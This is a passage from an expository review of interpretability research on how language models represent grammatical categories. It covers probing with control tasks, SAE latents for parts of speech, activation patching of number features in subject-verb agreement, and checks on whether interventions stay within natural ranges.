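Many researchers don't need a feature to implement a category, and on a pragmatic view its label only has to predict well enough for their purpose. Someone who wants a rough count of plural nouns in ordinary text could use the invented latent under either label and miss about one in ten. For that count, testing crossed cases and running interventions first would be a waste of effort.

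The philosophical accounts give the pragmatic view some support. Harding treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them. The formal definition alone lets a network implement far too many algorithms, so they also choose among the algorithms partly by how useful each one is for prediction.

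Its weakness is that a label chosen for one purpose can get used for another. One person may label the invented latent "plural noun" to count nouns, and another may then use that label to predict the model's verbs after words like "women", where the latent is active only 20% of the time. A safer label would include what the test found, for example "mostly words ending in -s, including singulars, and few irregular plurals; effect on verbs untested". This is longer and less appealing, but readers can see from it which of the four claims the evidence supports.

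## Reading categories from model activations

To test whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs, researchers usually start with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a word's category from the model's activations. A probe can score well on new sentences for at least two reasons. The model may have used context to represent "drink" as a noun in "the drink", or the activations may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned which words are usually nouns.

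### How far a lookup table gets

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a baseline program that memorises each word's most frequent part-of-speech tag (noun, verb, determiner and so on) and always assigns that tag, ignoring the rest of the sentence. On English newspaper text it is right about 92% of the time, while people and the best programs reach about 97%. In such text, 55% of the words have more than one possible tag, but the baseline still does well because one tag is usually much more common than the others. For example, "a" can be the name of a letter, but it is nearly always a determiner.

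A probe that scores 95% on this text therefore beats a lookup table by only three points. Only those three points are evidence that the probe detects more than word identity, and they come from words like "back", which is an adjective in "a back seat" and a verb in "senators back the bill".

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise words. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the 45 in their data and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be a preposition and "ran" always a plural noun. Then they trained the same kind of probe to predict these random tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to learn them word by word, and on words that were not in its training data it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang call this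 a control task and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested three probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. The linear probe bases its choice on weighted sums of the numbers in the activation. The other two add a hidden layer, which lets them combine those numbers in more complicated ways.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
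| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. Adding the large hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points, but it also let the probe memorise nearly all the random tags, so selectivity fell to 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points.

The two probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with the large hidden layer often labeled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had tagged it as singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate signals for plurality and for being a name, which would mean that it partly constructed the category itself.

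Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being easier to read near the input, so probes there can rely on it more. Probes also reached 96.3% accuracy on a network with random weights that took ELMo's word embeddings as input, so high accuracy didn't require a trained network above the embeddings.

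*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that control tasks are unnatural because they use random tags. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests in the study suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a score on random tags comes from the probe alone.

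That doubt seems justified. A probe can predict a word's random tag only if it can identify the word from the activation, so the same probe will do worse on a layer where word identity is harder to read. Selectivity may therefore be higher in a deeper layer only because that layer holds less accessible information about word identity, even if it holds no more grammatical information.

### What a layer adds to the word itself

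Another common check is to train a second probe on the input embeddings, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, and see whether the deeper layer scores higher. This can underrate the deeper layer. If that layer kept only information the embeddings lack, such as whether "drink" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, a probe on that layer alone might score lower than one on the embeddings.

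Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this problem by giving the probe both. With B for the embedding and φ for the activation, they measure

gain from the layer = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance. The first probe gets the embedding and the activation side by side, and the second gets the embedding and a row of zeros. With invented numbers, suppose probes on the embedding alone and on the activation alone both get 90% of words right. If a probe with both inputs also gets 90%, the activation has added nothing. If it gets 97%, the activation has added seven points, which the tie between the separate probes had hidden.

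By the ordinary comparison, ELMo's first layer held 0.20 bits more part-of-speech information than the embeddings, and its second layer held 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The second layer's deficit relative to the first shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, which means about half of the original deficit was information that the word itself supplied. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, the part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings lasted into the deeper layers, and only the information already in the embeddings faded. Both models are old, but the results are good evidence that activations can carry part-of-speech information that depends on the sentence.

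### 498 latents for 17 parts of speech

Bondielli and colleagues asked whether SAE latents correspond to parts of speech. They used Llama-3-8B and an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on layer 30, close to the model's output. Their text was about 252,000 English words that annotators had marked with 17 part-of-speech tags. For each tag, they trained a linear probe to separate words with that tag from all others, and ranked the latents by how strongly they counted towards the tag. They then took latents from the top of the ranking until 95% of the words with the tag activated at least one of them.

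The resulting 17 groups contain 498 different latents, under 0.4% of the dictionary, and 12% of these belong to more than one group. A classifier given only these latents chose the right tag for 87% of words, close to the result with all the latents. Accuracy fell to 69% when the researchers replaced half of the 498 with random latents, and to 24% when they replaced them all. So a small part of the dictionary contains most of the part-of-speech information that the probes can find in it, though no tag could be reduced to a single latent.

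The paper reports two different macro F1 scores for its main probe, 0.97 in the text and 0.78 in a table. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro F1 averages it over the tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.) The accuracy is 0.88 in both places. The lower macro F1 is almost certainly the right one. On a control task with random tags, the probe had an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro F1 of 0.42, and the text gives the gap between real and random tags as 34 to 37 points. The accuracies differ by 34 points, so the macro F1 scores should differ by 37, but a score of 0.97 would make them differ by 55. A score of 0.79 would give the 37-point gap, so 0.97 is probably 0.79 with the digits swapped, and 0.79 matches the table apart from rounding.

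Bondielli and colleagues conclude from this gap that word identity plays only a minor role. Their other baselines make that hard to accept:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents from layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Full activation at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Input embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The first row seems to refer to the 498 selected latents. According to the paper, this probe used about an eighth as many inputs as the others, and 498 is about an eighth of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. These latents did no better than the embeddings. A probe on embeddings can't distinguish "drink" as a noun from "drink" as a verb, so it can only learn each token's usual tag. The SAE probe's whole score could therefore come from information available before the model processed the sentence.

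The control task doesn't rule this out, because even a probe that uses only the word should do better on real tags than on random ones. Similar words tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned that "dog" and "cat" are nouns will probably get "fox" right without any context. Learning the random tags of "dog" and "cat" doesn't help it predict the random tag of "fox".

The tie doesn't prove that the latents ignore context either, since the two probes may have been right about different words. Conditional probing could check this. The full activation scored four points higher than the embeddings, so layer 30 probably has some contextual information that the selected latents miss. Testing words with two uses would be more direct, because a latent that tracks verbs should be active in "to drink" and inactive in "the drink". Bondielli and colleagues note that the latents for verbs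 and nouns overlap on such pairs, which suggests that some of them are active for a word regardless of how it is used.

### Small groups and false alarms

The paper's percentages imply 4 latents for coordinating conjunctions, 11 for determiners, 34 for nouns, 52 for verbs and 81 for adjectives. These differences may reflect the sizes of the word classes rather than how neatly the model represents each category. Conjunctions and determiners are closed classes, which have few members and rarely gain new ones, while speakers add new nouns, verbs and adjectives all the time. "And", "or" and "but" account for most English coordinating conjunctions. Three latents that each responded to one of these words could cover nearly the whole class without having anything in common, whereas covering adjectives in this way would take thousands.

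Bondielli and colleagues make the same point and read the sizes mainly as a measure of how varied the words in each class are. They found, for example, that the determiner latents behaved uniformly in test sentences where the determiner was always "the". The order of sizes also changes with depth, which makes size a poor guide to how abstract a category is. At layer 2, prepositions needed 71 latents and nouns only 12, but at layer 30 prepositions needed 16 and nouns 34.

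Group size also doesn't reflect false alarms, since a single latent that was active on every word would cover all the nouns. To see how separate the groups were, Bondielli and colleagues computed a score for each tag c on text they had not used to select the latents:

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′)

M(c, c′) is the share of words with tag c on which the group for tag c′ is active, and the sum runs over all 17 groups. If every group were equally active on the words with tag c, this distinctiveness score would be 1/17, or about 0.06. The average score was 0.27.

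That is well above chance, but the groups still overlap a lot. For nouns, M(c, c) is 0.949 and D is 0.336, so the sum is 0.949 / 0.336 ≈ 2.8. This means nearly three of the 17 groups, including the noun group, are active on a typical noun. For interjections the sum is about 10, perhaps partly because the annotation scheme tags words like "well" and "like" as interjections in some uses.

The paper says that a D of 1 would mean a group is active only on words with its own tag. But the formula depends on which groups are active on nouns, not on what other words the noun group is active on. A noun group that was active on every English word would score 1 if no other group were ever active on nouns.

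Such false alarms do lower precision. In a second test, the researchers put 160 nouns and 20 verbs into short sentences like "I see the dog" and "I walk", and treated every active group as a guess at the word's tag. Average recall was 0.94, so the right tag was nearly always among the guesses, but average precision was 0.19, so about four out of five guesses were wrong. Some of the wrong guesses came from latents that respond to the first word of any text. When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentences, these latents responded to the number instead of "I". Because the sentences were only two to five words long, these latents must have lowered precision, though the paper doesn't report precision without them.

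### Inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani asked a similar question about inflection. They trained linear probes and probes with a small hidden layer on 25 models, from BERT to models with about eight billion parameters, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Some probes predicted a word's inflectional label, such as "plural" or "past", and others predicted its lexeme. The probes could predict inflection at every depth, with accuracy mostly above 90% and somewhat lower in Turkish. They report selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes.

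The results for Llama-3-8B in English show where the selectivity comes from. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Depth | Accuracy on inflection | Selectivity | Accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.912 | 0.041 | 0.871 |
| One quarter | 0.971 | 0.516 | 0.455 |
| One half | 0.974 | 0.482 | 0.492 |
| Final layer | 0.962 | 0.497 | 0.465 |

Between the embeddings and the first quarter of the model, selectivity rose by 0.475. Only 0.059 of that came from higher accuracy on inflection, and the rest came from lower accuracy on random labels. Individual words became harder to identify, but inflection remained readable. This suggests that words with the same inflection share something in the deeper layers that doesn't depend on recognising each word.

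High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model has learned grammatical categories. Li and Subramani also probed Pythia-6.9B at several points in its training, starting after the first of 143,000 steps. Accuracy on inflection was already high at the earliest points, when the model had learned almost nothing, and improved only slightly afterwards. This is possible because even random embeddings distinguish one word from another, so a probe can memorise each word's inflection. Selectivity rose quickly over the first few points.

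The inflection labels also cover more than inflection. English words had eight possible labels, and 73% of the words were labeled "singular", "base" or "positive", the basic forms of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Much of the task was therefore to tell parts of speech apart. In Chinese, which has little inflection, the test set had three plurals among more than 6,300 words, so a good score there provides almost no evidence about grammatical number.

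The near-zero selectivity for lexemes may be due to the small number of word forms per lexeme in the data, rather than the loss of lexemes from the activations. The Chinese data have 11,184 lexemes for 11,237 word forms, so nearly every form has its own lexeme. This makes the real task almost the same as the control task, because both require the probe to memorise one label per form, and selectivity will be about zero regardless of the model. Russian has almost three forms per lexeme, and its selectivity reached 0.15 to 0.22 in the deeper layers of several models. But Turkish has about as many forms per lexeme as Russian, and most of its scores stayed near zero, so the number of forms can't be the whole explanation.

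### When a probe judges an intervention

Li and Subramani's steering experiments are weaker evidence than they seem that models use these inflectional features. The experiments pushed words like "jumped" towards the -ing form, and in most models 98 to 100% of words then received the new label. But Li and Subramani's own probe assigned that label, and a simple calculation shows why it would almost always do so.

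Let w be the direction along which a linear probe separates the two forms, with positive scores for -ing and negative scores for past tense. If x is the activation for a word, v is the average -ing activation minus the average past-tense one, and λ is the multiple of v that the researchers add, the new score is

w·(x + λv) = w·x + λ(w·v)

Suppose -ing forms score 0.8 on average and past-tense forms −0.8. Then w·v is 1.6, and with λ = 5 the intervention adds 8 to the score of every word. "Jumped" goes from about −0.8 to 7.2, so the probe classifies it as an -ing form. If λ is large enough, the intervention will appear to succeed on any linear probe that separates the two groups, including one trained on information that the model never uses.

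### Resemblance and some tracking

Both studies clearly support the claim that features in these models resemble grammatical categories. Directions in the activations separate inflectional labels with high accuracy, and small groups of latents are active on most words with a given part of speech.

The evidence for tracking is weaker, especially for latents. Conditional probing found part-of-speech information that the word alone doesn't supply, and the full activation in Llama-3-8B did better than the embeddings. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) predicted activations from known properties of the input, rather than the reverse, which lets researchers compare what correlated properties add. Syntactic and lexical properties each made an independent contribution, which would be hard to explain if the syntactic information were only word identity in another form.

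Other cues can still inflate a probe's score. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two probes for sentence structure on ordinary text and tested them on grammatical nonsense in the style of "Jabberwocky". Both probes did worse on the nonsense for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, one of them by an average of 15.4 percentage points. The probes had evidently relied partly on what words mean, though nonsense may also be harder for the models themselves.

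Neither the part-of-speech study nor the inflection study ran a comparable test on words that lack the usual signs of their category or have those of another. Li and Subramani did not separately examine forms with several functions, such as "walk", which can be an infinitive or a present tense. The low precision that Bondielli and colleagues found counts against saying that their groups, as they stand, track nouns or verbs. Neither study tested use or implementation, because neither changed an activation and then checked which words the model produced.

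## Changing number features and measuring verb agreement

Researchers test whether a model uses information about grammatical number by changing that information partway through a run and measuring which verb forms become more likely. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this with SAE latents in Pythia-70M, then repeated part of the study in the larger Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

### Swapping one value between two sentences

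Take the openings "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". The first could continue with "is" and the second with "are". Only one word differs, so any difference in the predicted verbs must come from that word. Activation patching uses such a pair to locate the part of the model that carries the difference:

1. Run the model on "The man that the dog sees" and record the value of one latent at "man".
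2. Run it on "The men that the dog sees" and record the predicted verbs.
3. Run the second opening again, but give the latent at "men" the value it had at "man", and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the predicted verbs with those from the two ordinary runs.

If the verbs shift towards the singular, the latent affects agreement. The reverse swap tests whether the latent can turn "is" into "are".

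Comparing only "is" with "are" would be risky, because a latent might affect those two words through the progressive ("is running"), just as it might affect "has" and "have" through the perfect ("has run"). Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore scored all 367 of their verb pairs at once. For each verb pair they took the log-ratio

r = ln(P(singular form) / P(plural form))

which is positive when the model prefers the singular. They multiplied it by a weight that favours verbs the model is likely to use:

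w = −1 / ln(P(singular form) + P(plural form))

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.02 and "are" 0.08, then r is ln 0.25 = −1.39, w is 0.43, and the pair adds −0.60 to the total. The weight matters because Pythia-70M often gets rare verbs wrong. After "The dogs that the cat sees", it wrongly prefers "shoots", with a probability of 0.00007, to "shoot", with 0.00005, but the pair's weight is 0.11, so it adds only 0.04. Two more factors shrink the score when a swap changes how likely the model is to use a given verb, or any verb, because such a swap has affected more than number.

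The result of a swap is easiest to read as the fraction of the gap that it closes. With invented scores, suppose the "man" opening scores 1.5 and the "men" opening −1.0, so the gap is 2.5. Giving "men" the latent's value from "man" raises its score to 0.4. The swap has closed

(0.4 − (−1.0)) / (1.5 − (−1.0)) = 1.4 / 2.5 = 0.56

of the gap. If the opposite swap lowers the "man" score from 1.5 to 0.85, it has closed 0.65 / 2.5 = 0.26. Solinsky and Pakhomov call these fractions strengths, and average them over many sentence pairs.

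### From "men" to "are"

They used four sets of openings, which differ in where the relevant noun is:

| Set | Example | The next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The men in the park | men |
| Relative clause | The men that the dog sees | men |
| Long relative clause | The birds that he's out in the woods looking for | birds |
| Inside the relative clause | The men that the dog | dog |

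In the relative-clause set, the path through Pythia-70M begins at the embedding of "men", where several plural latents have high values. The first feed-forward component, which runs before "men" has received information from other words, converts these into a second group of plural latents that includes latent 134. In the last layer, attention copies number information from "men" to "sees", the token from which the model predicts the next word. Latent 966, which promotes plural verbs, then has a high value at "sees". Setting latent 134 to its singular value closes 75% of the gap between latent 966's plural and singular values.

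The last step is the unembedding, where the model compares its final activation with a stored direction for each token in the vocabulary. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained an SAE on these directions too. Its latent 3016 is common to singular verbs such as "is", "involves" and "includes", and latent 2871 to plural ones such as "are" and "have". A plural noun promotes plural verbs, but in all four sets its larger effect was to lower latent 3016. So the model seems to favor singular verbs by default, and a plural noun suppresses that tendency. Solinsky and Pakhomov didn't compare places where a verb should come next with places where it shouldn't, so their results don't show what sets the default.

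A second route runs through the word after the noun, here "that". After a singular noun, latent 1119 is highly active at this word and suppresses latent 429, which promotes plural verbs. A plural noun makes latent 1119 less active, which allows latent 429 to become more active.

This second route also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the main noun is plural, latent 429 is high on every word of the relative clause, even where this leads to errors. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but 429 pushes it towards the plural. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed 429 at the last word, the model's preference for singular verbs increased. This is close to the test in Harding's third criterion, that correcting a feature's value should correct the error. It is probably the study's best evidence that one of these latents carries number information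 when the model runs normally.

Solinsky and Pakhomov could trace what attention copies from "men" to "sees", but not how attention picks out "men" as the subject. They looked for a "subject" latent in the vectors that an important attention head uses to match words. Of the 1,024 latents, 11.0% cut the link between noun and verb by more than half when removed, compared with 11.6% of random directions, so their SAE had evidently learned nothing useful from these vectors.

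### Eight plural latents in one model

Gemma and Llama each had one dominant number latent in the embeddings. For Pythia-70M, the table shows the strongest of eight latents. The first figure in each cell is the strength when the swap makes a plural opening singular, and the second is the strength when it makes a singular opening plural.

| Latent | Relative clause | Prepositional phrase | Inside the relative clause |
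|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 97 | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.74, 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b, 533 | 0.56, 0.26 | 0.47, 0.25 | 1.10, 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, 440 | 0.46, 0.69 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.88, 0.96 |

A strength of 1.10 means the swap overshot, so the plural opening led to a stronger singular preference than the singular opening did. These are large effects for a single latent at a single word. The quick screening method that worked for Pythia-70M missed important latents in the larger models, so Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every latent in the embedding SAEs, 16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama. But they checked only the embeddings of these models, so the finding about the route from noun to verb applies only to Pythia-70M.

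In Pythia-70M, the eight latents include 108, whose top words mostly refer to people, and 1173, whose top words mostly refer to concrete objects. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe 108 as marking human plurals. If 1173 were confined to objects, it should have little effect in sentences about people and animals. The subjects in the published examples are words like "man", "lawyers", "boys" and "dogs", yet on relative clauses both latents have a strength of 0.53 in the singular direction. Latent 1173 also had a strong effect in all four sets. It therefore looks more like a general plural latent with a bias toward objects than a marker of plural objects only.

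The strengths also can't be separate contributions, because on relative clauses the eight add up to 3.6 in the singular direction, more than three times the whole gap. This is probably partly because the latents overlap. Solinsky and Pakhomov measure a latent's value by how far the activation points in the latent's direction, and they note that many of the directions are not at right angles. Changing one plural latent therefore changes the others too. They also suspect that their SAEs split some features that should count as one. Since they changed these latents one at a time, we don't know how much of the gap the group would close together. We would need to know that before saying that the group implements the plural.

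### Effects that an intervention creates

An intervention may produce an effect that the model never produces by itself. Latent 961 in Pythia-70M's fifth layer, discussed in the first section, shows that this is a real concern. It promotes plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov set it by hand, but its natural value follows the nearer noun. In "The men that the dog sees", the nearer noun is the singular "dog", so the latent is low even though the next verb should be plural.

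They concluded that a strong effect isn't enough to support a proposed label. A latent's natural values should also fall into two separate ranges, one where the label applies and one where it doesn't. Latent 961 fails this check for agreement with the main noun. It may still have a function elsewhere, since agreement inside the relative clause relied partly on latents from the same feed-forward component that played no part in the other sets.

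The check on natural ranges answers the simplest form of the objection, and the swaps use only values that the latent takes in a matching sentence. But the combination of values across latents can still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 that includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though both coordinates are within their natural ranges. Giving "men" a singular value on one plural latent while leaving the other seven unchanged could also produce an unnatural combination.

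Pushing an activation outside its natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it matters if the change opens a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether anyone could detect this. In four language models, they planted hidden routes that stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence. Because they could switch the routes off, they knew which interventions depended on them. One task was verb agreement, with openings such as "The keys near the cabinet".

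The distance between the changed activation and natural ones was a poor guide to whether an effect was genuine. Checking the later units worked better. This method reruns the intervention while holding each later unit within the range it takes when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measures how much of the preference for one verb form disappears. The score is that drop divided by a typical natural preference, and it should be near zero for a genuine effect. For example, if the changed model's preference for "are" over "is" is 3 on a log scale but only 1 with the later units held in range, and a typical natural preference is 4, the score is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.

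In agreement tests on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, this score ranked interventions that relied on a planted route above genuine successes 88 to 100% of the time when the route pushed individual units out of range, compared with 50% for guessing. When every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the figure fell to 65% for both Pythia models. A version of the score that also checks combinations raised it to 83% for one and 75% for the other, so the problem behind the disc example is still not fully solved.

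The results for unmodified models are fairly reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units leaving their natural ranges. The exception was a search Liu and Chen ran in Qwen2.5-7B for any direction that would change the verb, excluding the main directions of variation and the direction an ordinary search had found. About 30% of its successes on agreement relied on later units leaving their natural ranges. Arora and colleagues had already found effects with the same kind of search in an untrained Pythia model with random weights. A direction found by searching for an effect therefore needs more checking than one an SAE found without reference to verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov used latents of the second kind, although they selected them partly by their effect on verbs.

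### Plural as a mark, singular as the default

Linguists describe number in languages like English in two ways. In a two-valued analysis, every noun has the value singular or plural, while in a privative analysis, plural nouns carry a mark and singular nouns carry none. A model that represents number the first way should have singular latents that activate on "man" as well as plural latents that activate on "men". A model that represents it the second way needs only plural latents, and uses a singular verb when none are active.

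Solinsky and Pakhomov initially hypothesized that "man" would carry a singular latent, which attention would copy to the end of the sentence. But across the three models and three of the sets, 14 of the 15 embedding latents that closed more than a fifth of the gap were higher on plural nouns. The exception was latent 5548 in Llama, with a strength of 0.32 in each direction, and it passed the threshold only for agreement inside the relative clause. In Pythia-70M, singular noun latents appeared only in the set with long relative clauses.

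The abstract instead describes the features for singular nouns and singular verbs as "not as effective" as the plural ones. This understates the difference for nouns, because most of the tests had no singular features to compare. It is also hard to reconcile with the verb results, where suppressing the singular-verb latent 3016 mattered more than promoting plural verbs, although it does fit some weaker singular-verb latents on the route through "that". The results support a privative analysis of nouns in the embeddings but not of the whole model. The unembedding has latents for both singular and plural verbs, and latent 1119, which is high after a singular noun, looks like a positive marker of the singular.

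In their discussion, Solinsky and Pakhomov also cite an asymmetry in activation patching as a sign that the singular carries no mark in all three models. If they mean the difference between the two directions of the swap, the inference is weak, because the difference is reversed for Llama's dominant latent. An unmarked singular also doesn't imply such a difference. If the plural were a single mark, removing it from "men" and adding it to "man" should each close the whole gap.

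The lack of singular latents is better evidence, but the SAE itself could have caused it. Suppose a model represents singular and plural as opposite values, so that "dog" is (1, −1) and "dogs" is (1, 1), where the first coordinate means "noun" and the second gives grammatical number. An SAE could learn three latents, for "noun", "singular" and "plural", and use two of them for each word. It could also learn just two latents, with directions (1, −1) and (0, 1). Then "dog" needs only the first, and "dogs" needs the first plus twice the second. This dictionary uses fewer latents per word on average, so SAE training should favour it. A researcher would label its latents "noun" and "plural" and conclude that the singular is unmarked, although the model represents the two values symmetrically.

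The model's behavior is a safer guide to whether the singular is a default. In Pythia-70M, a plural main noun interferes with agreement with a later singular noun ("The lawyers that the minister") more than a singular main noun interferes with agreement with a later plural. Psycholinguists have found a similar imbalance in people's agreement errors. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the imbalance comes from the language both people and models learn from.

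### The same latents in many languages

The tokens that latent 2871 promotes most in Pythia-70M include three plural verbs from other languages: Portuguese "são" ("are"), French "sont" ("are") and Italian "hanno" ("have"). These would be unexpected if the latent represented only a collection of English verb forms.

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for this kind of sharing in 23 languages, using Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model built to be multilingual. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe on the model's middle layer, estimated how much each SAE latent influenced the probe's answer, and kept the top 32. To save computing time, they used attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a latent by the slope of the output with respect to that latent. These estimates can be wrong; in Pythia-70M, a simple version of the method found only one of three plural latents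 that had a strong effect inside relative clauses. Brinkmann and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten steps.

For some concepts, the languages shared up to 50% of their top latents, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of 32, that is about 21 latents. Two random sets from a dictionary of 32,768 would almost never share even one. One latent was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages with gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed the latents that mattered in at least two languages, the accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%.

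This is strong evidence that the latents carry grammatical information across languages, but the probe's failure doesn't show whether they also affect what the model writes. To test that, the researchers had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single latent for tense, gender or number. This often changed the translation in the intended way and rarely changed the other concepts, though for some concepts one latent wasn't enough.

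The translation experiment is weaker than the swaps in Pythia-70M by the standard of natural ranges, because Brinkmann and colleagues set latents to multiples of the highest value they had observed. They tuned the multiple for each concept and language, and some outputs broke down into repetition. They also noticed that some latents that strongly affected the probe had little effect on the model's writing. The experiment shows that one direction can push several languages towards the plural, which would be surprising if each language had its own number features. But the model may not rely on that direction when it translates normally.

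### The same units for different kinds of agreement

Solinsky and Pakhomov measured only verbs, but in English, words such as "these" and "themselves" must also agree in number with a noun. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use the same parts to handle these kinds of agreement. The study used seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 67 grammatical phenomena from a benchmark, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other breaks a rule, as "these dog" does.

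Their units are single positions in the activations, not SAE latents. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units whose activity at the last token differed most between the good and bad sentences. In Gemma-3-4B that is 870 units, and two random sets of that size would share about 9. The method is consistent, since repeating the search on each half of a phenomenon's sentences gave two sets that shared 63 to 95% of their units.

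They then compared the sets for different phenomena. These are average overlaps over the seven models:

| Kind of agreement | With the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these dogs") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb ("the dogs are") | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the dogs ... themselves") | 23% | 15% | 6% |

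Different kinds of agreement shared about three times as many units with one another as with the rest of grammar. Most of the benchmark's other groupings, such as quantifiers and irregular forms, showed no such pattern. The units for two determiner tests overlapped by 86%, even though one test creates the error by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner, so the units don't just respond to the form of one word.

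A control experiment makes the result less clear. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. This is lower than the 15 to 23% overlap between kinds of agreement, which they take as a sign that the agreement units are mainly syntactic. But 13% is also about twice the overlap between agreement and other kinds of grammar. Some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected noun or verb.

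The evidence from other languages is mixed as well. In Russian, which they tested only in Gemma, different kinds of agreement overlapped with each other by 22 to 26% and with other grammar by 16 to 19%. In Chinese, the overlaps between kinds of agreement were only 0.5 to 2.5%, hardly above chance, and one kind overlapped more with other grammar than with agreement. According to the abstract, the pattern holds in all three languages, but in Chinese it holds only within some kinds of agreement. This may reflect the language more than the model, since Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, and the Chinese tests covered pronouns and classifiers, the words that link a number to a noun.

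For subject-verb agreement in Gemma, languages with similar grammar shared more units. The correlation between grammatical similarity and shared units was 0.46 across 1,586 pairs drawn from 57 languages. Czech and Serbo-Croatian, the closest pair in a wider comparison of 90 languages, shared 72% of their units. Closely related languages also have many words and endings in common, so grammar may not be the only reason for the overlap.

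To test whether models use these units, the researchers set the top 1% of units for each phenomenon to zero and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 when they set random units to zero. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek's 7B model. Setting units to zero can also push a model's activations outside their natural range, and the study has no check like Liu and Chen's.

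Each of these tests removed the units for a phenomenon and measured the effect on that same phenomenon. If one set of units carries number for both verbs and pronouns, removing the units found with "the dogs are" should also damage the choice between "itself" and "themselves". Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the role of the shared units still needs causal tests. Even a positive result wouldn't show whether the units represent the plural itself, because the researchers selected units that respond differently to correct and incorrect agreement. A unit that responds equally to "these dog" and "this dogs" is responding to the mismatch, and its activity doesn't indicate whether the noun is singular or plural.

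## Knowledge tied to particular words and forms

Most of the experiments so far averaged over many words, which can hide differences in how a model treats each one. For example, "walk" can be a noun or a verb. In the simplest case, its activation as a verb is the sum of one part shared by all uses of "walk" and another shared by all verbs. A direction for the "verb" part would then capture everything the model adds when "walk" is a verb. But the activation might also contain information specific to "walk" as a verb, which neither part includes. The model could then have a real "verb" direction that leaves out this information.

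Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how well activations fit the simple sum. For each word, they averaged its activations over its uses as a noun and, separately, over its uses as a verb. They then divided each average into four parts:

M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

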